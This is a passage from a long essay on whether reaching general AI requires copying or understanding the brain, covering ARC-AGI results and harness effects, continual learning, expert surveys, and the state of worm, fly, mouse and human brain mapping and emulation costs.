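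Lake and Baroni also gave one of the invented languages to 25 people, who produced exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the network. They had trained the network to make typical human mistakes about as often as people do, so the match is less impressive than it looks. More importantly, the network acquired systematicity from practice, without anyone building the parts and rules into it. Fodor and Pylyshyn had given people little reason to expect this.

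The network still got all of SCAN's longer commands wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new task is of the same general kind as the practice tasks, and fails otherwise. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already handled the longer commands by giving a language model 14 examples and having it break each command into shorter ones. The model got at least 99% right on every SCAN test, but people had chosen how to break up the commands, and SCAN may have been in the model's training text.

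### Puzzles with an unfamiliar rule

François Chollet designed a series of tests in which the rule itself is new. He published the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured input grids with their outputs, then a new input for which the solver has to draw the output. In one public puzzle, the inputs contain green lines on a black background, and in the outputs any black squares enclosed by the green lines are yellow. The solver has to infer "fill the enclosed areas" and colour every square of the new grid correctly. A rule such as "turn a black square yellow if there is green on both sides" might fit some of the examples but would fail on a shape with a gap in its outline.

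For five years most AI systems scored below 20% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In 2024 a competition with a large prize attracted more than 1,430 teams, and the winner scored 55.5%. ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder by combining several rules in each. The best model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the winner of that year's competition scored 24.03% with limited computing. The leading entries proposed a solution, checked it against the examples and revised it until it fitted. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 95.0%.

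ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet's definition of intelligence also includes efficiency. The preview games had eight to ten levels, and each new level added something to work out.

A program can finish some games of this kind by trying everything, without understanding them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that the preview allowed up to 96,000 moves in a single game. The full version therefore compares the number of moves a program makes with the number people needed. When the full version was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% after rescoring. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending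 on how the testers connected it to the games.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the game's screens to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and it determines what the model can remember between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and replaces the record of the game with a summary when the record gets too long.

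OpenAI had explained why this matters two months earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traced much of the trouble to memory. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text.

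ARC Prize also varied how much effort GPT-6 Astra put into reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to the last row. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher than its best result with the standard harness. With the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because a model that does less hidden reasoning writes more of its working in the notes it can keep.

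The headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains nothing about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same settings. The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra played games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, but the new model plainly contributed a great deal. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, say that their harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. If that result holds up, several models had the ability by the summer of 2026 and mainly lacked a good way to remember.

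Progress over time is fairly measured by comparing scores on the standard harness, which rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. But that harness makes a system forget everything after each move except its notes, and people would also do badly under that restriction. There is no reason to impose it when asking what a learned system can do. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, because deciding what to note is part of the task.

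### General ability or practice for the test

Astra couldn't have memorised solutions to the scored games, since they are not public, but it could have been trained on similar games. Developers can play the 25 public games and build any number of others like them, as Lake and Baroni did when they generated 100,000 small languages. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports signs of such preparation for the earlier puzzles. A leading model used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the testers' instructions hadn't mentioned it.

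Low initial scores on each new version also suggest that earlier gains were partly specific to the test. Models that had made good progress on the grid puzzles still scored under 1% when the games came out. If they had learned to deal with unfamiliar rules in general, they should have done better. OpenAI's findings weaken this argument, since forgetting explains some of those low scores, but they don't refute it, because GPT-5.6 Sol still missed most of the available points with its memory restored.

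The number of moves Astra took is better evidence of general ability. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games. A player who needs few moves can't be relying on blind search, so Astra must have worked out the rules of each game quickly.

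Its notes partly show how it did this. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured mechanism and the second is its new length. ARC Prize calls the notes a compact symbolic model of the game. Their parts keep their meaning in new combinations, which is the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind needs. Nobody wrote this notation for Astra, so a trained network may be able to get a symbol system by learning to write one down.

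Astra scored near 100%, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. That gap doesn't mean Astra plays far better than people in every respect. People can solve every game, but their average is lower because some testers fail some games and slow solutions earn less. Counting moves also leaves out everything the player learned beforehand. As with the driving lessons, Astra's few dozen moves came after training on far more data than a person ever sees.

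The games are also tidier than most intellectual work, because they always respond to a move in the same way and each has a definite goal. For this reason, ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that GPT-6.2 Astra is AGI. Later results on ARC-AGI-3 can add little, since scores have almost no room left to rise. When OpenAI released Astra in November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% and that users were complaining of faults. In December, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that the model had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness".

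### Longer and less tidy work

Scores in mathematics have risen similarly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, designed to take specialists a long time. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved. Problems this hard can't all resemble something in a textbook. But a computer can check the answers, so developers can give models plenty of practice in mathematics.

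METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in early 2026. METR doesn't consider its tasks reliable for measuring anything longer. A model has to deal with many unforeseen difficulties to finish two days' work. But most of METR's tasks involve software, and an employer would expect an employee to succeed much more than half the time.

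Reliability matters more as work gets longer. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it completes the whole task is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The same model could score 95% on a test that gives marks for each correct step and 36% on one that counts only finished tasks. This difference matters for OSWorld 2.0, in which models carry out long tasks with ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, including marks for partly completed tasks. Scores for completing whole tasks have been low.

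Consistency is also a problem for learned systems in office work. A human analyst who got a question right one day would rarely get it wrong the next. OpenAI's newer Astra answered 62.5% of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, Astra would be getting about 91% right on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62.

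Research is even harder to practise, because nobody has a list of right answers. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, the judges had answered the same questions themselves, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the agents failed at deciding what would make a good answer, which the tests above leave out.

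Networks therefore generalise best where developers can supply many practice problems and check the answers automatically. This limit of present training methods isn't yet evidence that developers must copy or understand the brain to supply the missing ability, because networks may also get better at judging open-ended work with practice once developers find a way to score it.

### Learning after training ends

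Astra may learn the rules of a game in a few dozen moves, but its weights don't change. It keeps what it learned only in its notes and in the temporary values computed during in-context learning. An assistant that works like this can look up a note about the supplier that bills twice. But a skill such as calming a particular angry customer is much harder to write down, and a year's notes on everything would be too long to read before each task.

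Developers could let the weights go on changing while people use a model. The trouble is that new learning tends to destroy old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The two-weight spam filter is enough to show how it happens. After its correction, it had a weight of 0.4 for "free" and −0.4 for "meeting". Suppose its owner starts a job where colleagues keep writing "Are you free?". The filter blocks the first of these messages, because its total is 0.4, and the training rule lowers the weight for "free" by 0.1. After four such mistakes the weight is 0, and the messages get through. But now the old spam about a free prize totals

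(0 × 2) + (−0.4 × 1) = −0.4

so the filter lets that through too. It learned the new messages by changing a weight that the old ones depended on. In a large network, almost every weight affects a great many skills. During ordinary training, developers avoid the problem by mixing all kinds of examples together, but a system that learns on the job meets them in whatever order they come.

Letting a model keep learning after release also poses practical problems. Developers test a model beforehand, and one that keeps changing could lose a skill or develop unwanted behavior after the tests. Millions of people may also share one set of weights, so something the model learned from one customer could reach another.

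Research from 2025 and 2026 has reduced forgetting but not eliminated it. In June 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a language model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. The model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage without the text in its input, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on more.

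In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues presented a way to reduce forgetting. Their model had a large memory layer, and each piece of text used only a small part of it. To teach the model a new fact, they changed only the few memory entries that the fact used much more than other text did. When they instead adjusted all the weights of an ordinary model, its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. With their method, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. A month later, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed networks whose parts learn at different speeds, so that some parts take in recent events while others change slowly. Sutton's idea of giving each weight its own learning speed is similar.

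These methods mostly teach a model separate facts and passages, which is far less than learning a job. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so an advance here would matter a great deal for AGI. The brain keeps old skills while learning new ones every day, so it is an obvious place to look for one, and Google's researchers mention it as an inspiration. But Lin's method came from asking which of its entries a network uses for a given fact, and didn't need an account of how people remember.

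### What researchers think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks poor generalisation is the most basic fault of current models. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He described a model that fixes a bug in a program but introduces another, then fixes that one when the user complains and brings back the first. Yet the same model does extremely well in programming competitions.

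Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competition problems for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and later has a better career. He suggested that developers produce models like the first student because they choose training tasks that resemble the tests.

Sutskever also considered whether evolution explains the difference. It might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He inferred that people may simply have a better general method of learning. If so, the brain uses a principle that engineers lack. He didn't say that engineers must study the brain to find it, and he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person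 was 5 to 20 years away.

Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. This is strong evidence against the claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people, at least for short, self-contained tasks. But Sutskever was complaining that models do better on tests than in use, and a higher test score doesn't show that this gap has closed. The rejected research papers and the inconsistent spreadsheet answers are closer to the problem he described.

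Many researchers shared his doubts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could give that answer because they think current methods need a better memory or a way to plan, or because they want to copy the cortex. The result therefore doesn't show that respondents thought AGI requires copying or understanding the brain, or that they thought it was impossible.

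The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if it does arrive by then, expected it in 2050. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a machine to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both surveys came before GPT-6 Astra, and the experts' record on earlier forecasts is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

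### What would count for or against borrowing from the brain

A failure on a test shows that a system lacks something, but not where engineers will find it. In 2017 the failure on "jump twice" seemed to show a lack of mental structure, and a network with a brain-like division of labour did better. Six years later an ordinary network that was trained differently got almost the entire test right. Supporters of the principles claim therefore need to compare two learners that have the same data and computing, only one of which uses a mechanism from the brain. If that learner keeps its advantage as both grow and as engineers improve the other, that would be evidence that the mechanism matters. Convolution's advantage disappeared once there were enough training images.

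For new kinds of task, the most informative result will be how models score on the first day of a test whose format nobody has practised. If they do about as well as people, using the memory they have in ordinary use, it will be hard to argue that learning from examples produces only specialised systems. If scores on each new format again start near zero and rise only after months of targeted training, current methods learn one family of tasks at a time, and Sutskever's idea of a missing principle becomes more plausible.

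Learning on the job could provide the clearest evidence. If developers used methods like Lin's to build a system that worked in one office for a year, got steadily better at the work and kept its other skills, one of the best remaining reasons to borrow from the brain would be gone. If they kept failing until they copied something like the way the hippocampus passes new memories on to the cortex, that would be the best example so far supporting the principles claim.

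None of these results would strongly support the emulation claim. Even if language models stopped improving, engineers would still have other designs to try, including LeCun's world models.

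## How far brain emulation has come, and what machine learning does for it

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. But machine learning has helped researchers become much better at mapping and recording brains since Sandberg and Bostrom described a route to brain emulation in 2008. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews this progress.

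They distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's output, from an emulation, which has to produce that output through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on a person's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

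### Where five species stand

The table combines the review's findings with Schons's estimates and the Allen Institute's description of the mouse model. The estimates, from *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, give the number of neurons that researchers have recorded individually and simultaneously in each species.

| Species | Neurons | Share recorded at once | Wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
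| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 50% | Complete, from several animals | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 80% | Whole brain scanned, checking unfinished | Single circuits, short-term prediction of activity |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1% | Complete | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2% | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
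| Human | 86 billion | Near 0% | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Simplified network of human size |

An emulation needs both a map of the brain's wiring and recordings of its activity, preferably from the same animal, and such pairs are very rare. The fly has an excellent map, but few of its neurons have been recorded together. Zebrafish recordings are good, but the map isn't finished. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish and are now mapping the same fish's brain, so that fish may soon provide the best combination of the two.

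### Why the worm has not been enough

John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work in which they traced neurons by hand on printed microscope images. OpenWorm, a community project, has been building a simulated worm since 2011. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, has 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. It crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it, but it does little else and can't learn.

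The map of the worm's neurons has been less useful than people hoped because it shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds. To measure a neuron's electrical behaviour precisely, researchers have to cut open an immobilised worm, and they can measure only a few cells at a time. The BAAIWorm team checked its models of five neurons against such measurements and estimated the properties of the others from neurons with similar functions.

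Neurons also influence each other without a direct connection. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel between cells. Researchers activated neurons one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often spread differently than the map predicted. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes neuropeptides.

Two worms of the same age can also differ in up to 40–50% of their connections, and White's map combined pieces of several animals. A model fitted to data from many worms may therefore represent an average that matches none of them.

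Copying a worm may still be possible. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, no single laboratory has all the skills needed for a complete worm model, and the data come from experiments designed for other purposes. Zanichelli and colleagues think a well-funded joint project could probably settle many of the open questions. But work on the worm shows that a complete wiring map is a much smaller part of an emulation than it sounds.

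### The virtual fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Social media posts went further and said Eon had uploaded a fly.

Eon's own technical account is more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team combined existing models of a fly's brain and body. The program repeats four steps every 15 thousandths of a second:

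1. If the fly tastes sugar or gathers virtual dust, activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. Calculate how the activity spreads through about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections.
3. Read a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and convert their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "walk faster".
4. Pass the instructions to separate controllers that move the body, then work out what the fly now senses.

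The walking controllers learned from examples of how real flies walk, so the wiring map influences when the simulated fly turns, eats or cleans itself, but not how it coordinates its six legs. The team used only a few of the more than 1,000 command neurons in a real fly, and chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. It calls the simulated fly's vision somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects behaviour, and says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The team also warns against treating the simulation as proof that wiring alone can reproduce an animal's whole range of behaviour.

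Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body this capable can make almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, look like fly behaviour. The neuroscientist Randal Koene co-founded the foundation to promote brain emulation, so it has no reason to want claims of an upload to fail. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Robin Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment.

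Researchers at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly can walk without a fly's wiring map, so its walking can be misleading evidence that a fly's brain has been copied. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the wiring map of the worm, which has no legs, to the virtual fly's body and trained a network by trial and error to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. Bing Brunton, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* that her team began the project before Eon released its video.

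One reviewer of the sphinx paper noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. Another asked the team to repeat the experiment with shuffled connections, which would show whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. Whatever the result, the sphinx shows that a simulated animal can behave convincingly with the wrong brain.

The brain model in Eon's fly is better supported by evidence than the video. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the model in 2024 and showed that it predicted how real neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. Shiu also worked on Eon's fly and co-wrote the 2025 review. He discloses in the review's online edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, that he owns shares in Eon.

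Researchers are now filling in the part that Eon left to trained controllers. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, which resembles a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes two circuits in the fly that may generate rhythmic movements. A model that could walk using such circuits, without a trained controller, would be much better evidence of emulation.

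### Scanning and tracing

To map a brain, researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. They then trace every neuron from slice to slice. Neural networks now do most of this tracing. People outline the cells in some images, and a network learns from these examples to identify which pixels in other images belong to the same cell. Sometimes it splits one neuron into pieces or joins two, so people have to check the results.

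Checking is slow. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole human brain would take

3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

or about 150 million people working full time for a year. The latest networks make at least ten times fewer of the most important errors, which greatly reduces the checking. Together with faster microscopes, better tracing has cut the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and Schons puts their cost at over $1,000 each. Even at $1,000, a mouse brain would cost $70 billion and a human brain $86 trillion, so the price has to fall a long way.

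Machine learning is well suited to tracing neurons in brain images, because people can produce correct examples and check the results. Emulation now relies on machine learning, which is also a competing route to general intelligence, so better learning methods may bring both approaches closer to success.

Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it has, and that chemistry affects how strongly one neuron influences another. In a newer technique, expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, so an ordinary light microscope can show very small structures and coloured labels on chosen proteins. When Schons wrote his guide in 2025, nobody had produced a complete wiring map with such labels.

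### Working out how each cell behaves

A wiring map without cell properties is like a circuit diagram that doesn't give the values of the components. Recording a living brain can supply some of those values, but often not enough. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and that A and B were always active together during the recording. C's response to one signal from each was 1. If C simply adds its inputs, then

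effect of A + effect of B = 1

The effects of A and B on C could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each. A longer recording doesn't help if A and B keep firing together. A researcher has to silence A and see whether C still responds. Researchers can do this with optogenetics, which involves altering neurons genetically so that light turns them on or off.

Researchers can do such experiments across much of a worm's nervous system, but a mouse's brain is too large and opaque. Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain at this level of detail may not be possible until late this century, if at all. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest studying small animals first, to learn how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine what it does. Modellers could then predict the behaviour of mammalian neurons from a scan.

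There is some evidence that this could work. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues built a very simple model of a zebrafish circuit that controls eye movements, with about 3,000 neurons, and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. But that circuit does one well-understood job. A rule learned from flies and fish would have to generalise to human neurons, and nobody could check most of its predictions in a living person.

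### How cells change

Even a model that behaved correctly for a minute might go wrong over a day, because the brain keeps changing. Synapses grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks some disappear and new ones form. To find the rules that govern these changes, researchers would want to examine the same synapses in full detail before and after an animal learns something. But the scan destroys the tissue, so they can examine each synapse this way only once.

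Researchers can instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and destroy different samples at different times. They have found rules that fit such experiments, but don't know how well those rules describe a brain in ordinary life. Sleep, stress, hormones and many drugs affect memory through chemical processes that most models leave out. A copied person with slightly wrong rules might hold a sensible conversation at first, then gradually lose the ability to remember or to control their emotions.

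This matters for AGI because a machine that can't learn doesn't count as one. In the online edition of their review, Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal emulation by its neurons, cell types, wiring and timing, and don't list long-term changes in its connections. An emulated human brain could meet that standard and still be unable to learn a new job. Schons sets a higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which must grow and remove connections as a brain does.

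### How much understanding copying needs

Hanson's argument that copying a brain takes no understanding works only if modellers can keep every detail. They can't, so they have to find out which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a central unsolved problem and list glial cells (the brain's other main cell type besides neurons), neuropeptides and direct electrical connections among the details that might be essential.

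Carboncopies Foundation adds that the answer depends on what the copy is for. A model meant to reproduce a mind needs the right internal activity, even when that activity doesn't show in its behaviour. The foundation therefore wants modellers to compare activity in small simulated circuits with activity in a living animal, instead of checking whether a virtual fly reaches its food.

Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic about copying a brain without working out what its circuits do, because a modeller who doesn't know what a circuit is for can't easily tell a useful quirk of its cells from an accident.

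Emulation therefore needs more understanding than Hanson suggested, though much less than the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves had in mind. Researchers mostly need to understand how cells work and change, and over the past two decades they have found this hard to learn, even in a worm.

### What a human copy might cost to run

A memo from 2026 estimates the cost of running a human emulation. Its author wrote it with the help of an AI model, which produced most of the detailed calculations, and the memo calls the figures rough. It starts with a fairly detailed model that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, using about eight operations each time:

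1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The neurons add only about 2%. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ suitable operations per second, so the calculations alone would take about 200,000 chips.

Most of those updates are unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, so a program could update a synapse only when a signal reaches it. It could also use less precise arithmetic. With both savings, fewer than 10,000 chips could do the calculations, even after the memo adds simple rules for learning. The harder problem is then memory, because the chips must store the state of every synapse. The memo assumes that a modeller can leave out many of the weakest synapses and fit the rest into about 2 petabytes, or 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

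2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ = 25,000 chips

The memo rounds this to 20,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, one hour of a person's thought would cost about $40,000. The memo's full range is $20,000 to $80,000.

The starting figures agree with the review, which gives about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain. The savings are much less certain, since nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works without its weakest synapses. The largest test so far also went much more slowly than the memo assumes. According to Schons, researchers ran a basic model of human size on about 14,000 chips, and it was 120 times slower than a real brain because the chips couldn't exchange data fast enough. At the memo's price per chip, an hour of brain activity would have cost

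14,000 × 120 × $2 ≈ $3.4 million

Better software and faster links between chips could greatly reduce the computing power that brain emulation needs. But copying the brain's mechanism may always take much more computing power than matching its abilities. The memo's starting figure for emulation is 14,000 times the 10¹⁵ operations per second that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to do the brain's tasks.

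### Models trained on brain activity

Modellers who can't measure a cell's properties can try to learn them from data. The most direct way is to train a network to predict what a brain will do next from what it has just done. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this with recordings from 284 worms, and their best models predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds. The models improved with more data, and from that trend the review estimates that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

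Jan-Matthis Lueckmann, Alexander Immer and colleagues trained networks on about two hours of neural activity from the zebrafish whose brain researchers are now mapping. The networks predicted the next moment better than later ones, and adding data from two other fish didn't help. Zanichelli and colleagues think such networks need much more data because they have little built-in biological knowledge. Sample efficiency is therefore a problem for emulation too, and brain recordings are far scarcer than text.

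In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex, which researchers call a digital twin. They showed videos to mice, recorded neurons in that area and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. The network could also predict responses to kinds of video it hadn't been trained on, and it needed only a little new data to work for another mouse. A researcher can try thousands of images on the twin and then test the most interesting ones on a live animal.

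Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, connected it according to a wiring map, and trained it on a task that involves detecting motion. Training set the properties that the map leaves out. The network then predicted how real cells respond, though the group had not fitted it to recordings of them. So the right wiring and the right task can together reveal a good deal about cells that nobody has measured. But the network describes a typical fly, because the group built it from a repeated template instead of one animal's exact connections.

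### When a fitted model counts as an emulation

The mouse twin is a simulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. It predicts what the neurons do using connections produced by training, not the mouse's own. Lappalainen's network is closer to an emulation because its connections come from the fly.

Interventions can separate the two better than predictions can. In the example of neurons A, B and C, a model that gave all the effect to A and one that gave it all to B would predict the recording equally well. But if a researcher silenced A, the two models would predict opposite results, and at most one could match the animal. If a model kept passing such tests on cells and situations outside its training data, there would be a strong case for calling it an emulation, even if learning had set many of its numbers. It should also do better than the same model with shuffled wiring, because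 otherwise the map may be contributing nothing, as in the sphinx.

The level of detail still matters, because a model could reproduce every neuron's firing for an hour without having any rules for long-term memory. Such a model would not emulate a mind that learns over years.

### Training AI on brain recordings

Brain data might also help developers build AI that isn't a copy of a brain. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) suggests adding brain recordings to the text and images that developers already use to train large models. Donoso argues that because people's words and actions come from their brains, recordings may contain information about how people think that never appears in what they write. For example, a student's essay shows the final argument but not the doubts the student considered and dismissed.

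Because such recordings are expensive, Donoso would save them for a few important stages of training. Developers now often ask people to rate a model's answers and train it to earn high ratings. Developers could add signals from the raters' brains, which might show how strongly a rater prefers one answer or how certain the rater is. They could also use brain recordings of people solving problems to help a model reason step by step.

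Earlier experiments have used brain signals to improve image recognition and the control of robots, but Donoso presents no test of the idea on a general-purpose model. Scanners outside the skull blur together the activity of many thousands of neurons, so it isn't clear how much their data would add to a vast amount of text. Donoso also works for a neurotechnology company.

If the method worked, it would support only a fairly weak form of the principles claim, that the brain is a useful source of training data. To show that AGI needs such data, someone would have to find an ability that models gain from brain recordings but can't gain from more text, practice or experience.

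### Which could come first

The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of zebrafish and fruit fly brains in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. One of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 review, so the forecast comes partly from people working on the problem, who know it better than most but may also be hopeful about their own field.

Forecasts for AGI vary widely. If AGI arrives around 2050, as the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected, a human brain emulation that is a few decades away could arrive at about the same time. Under the memo's forecast of AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, emulation has almost no chance of coming first.

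More funding could shorten the wait. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, far less than companies now spend on AI in a single year. But the zebrafish and fly emulations would have to come first, and they would have to pass much harder tests than walking to virtual food. Researchers would then need a reliable way to predict from a scan what mammalian neurons do, rules for how synapses change over months, and much cheaper brain mapping.

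All of these would probably rely on machine learning. Emulation would therefore come first only if learning systems could trace 86 billion neurons and infer how they behave before becoming generally intelligent themselves. That could happen, since tracing cells is a narrow task with answers that people can check, and AGI may need something that current methods lack. If AGI came first, it could do much of the remaining work on emulation. By the memo's estimate, a human brain emulation would still take at least about a year after that, because researchers would have to grow and test neurons, try the whole process on mice, and preserve and scan a human brain.
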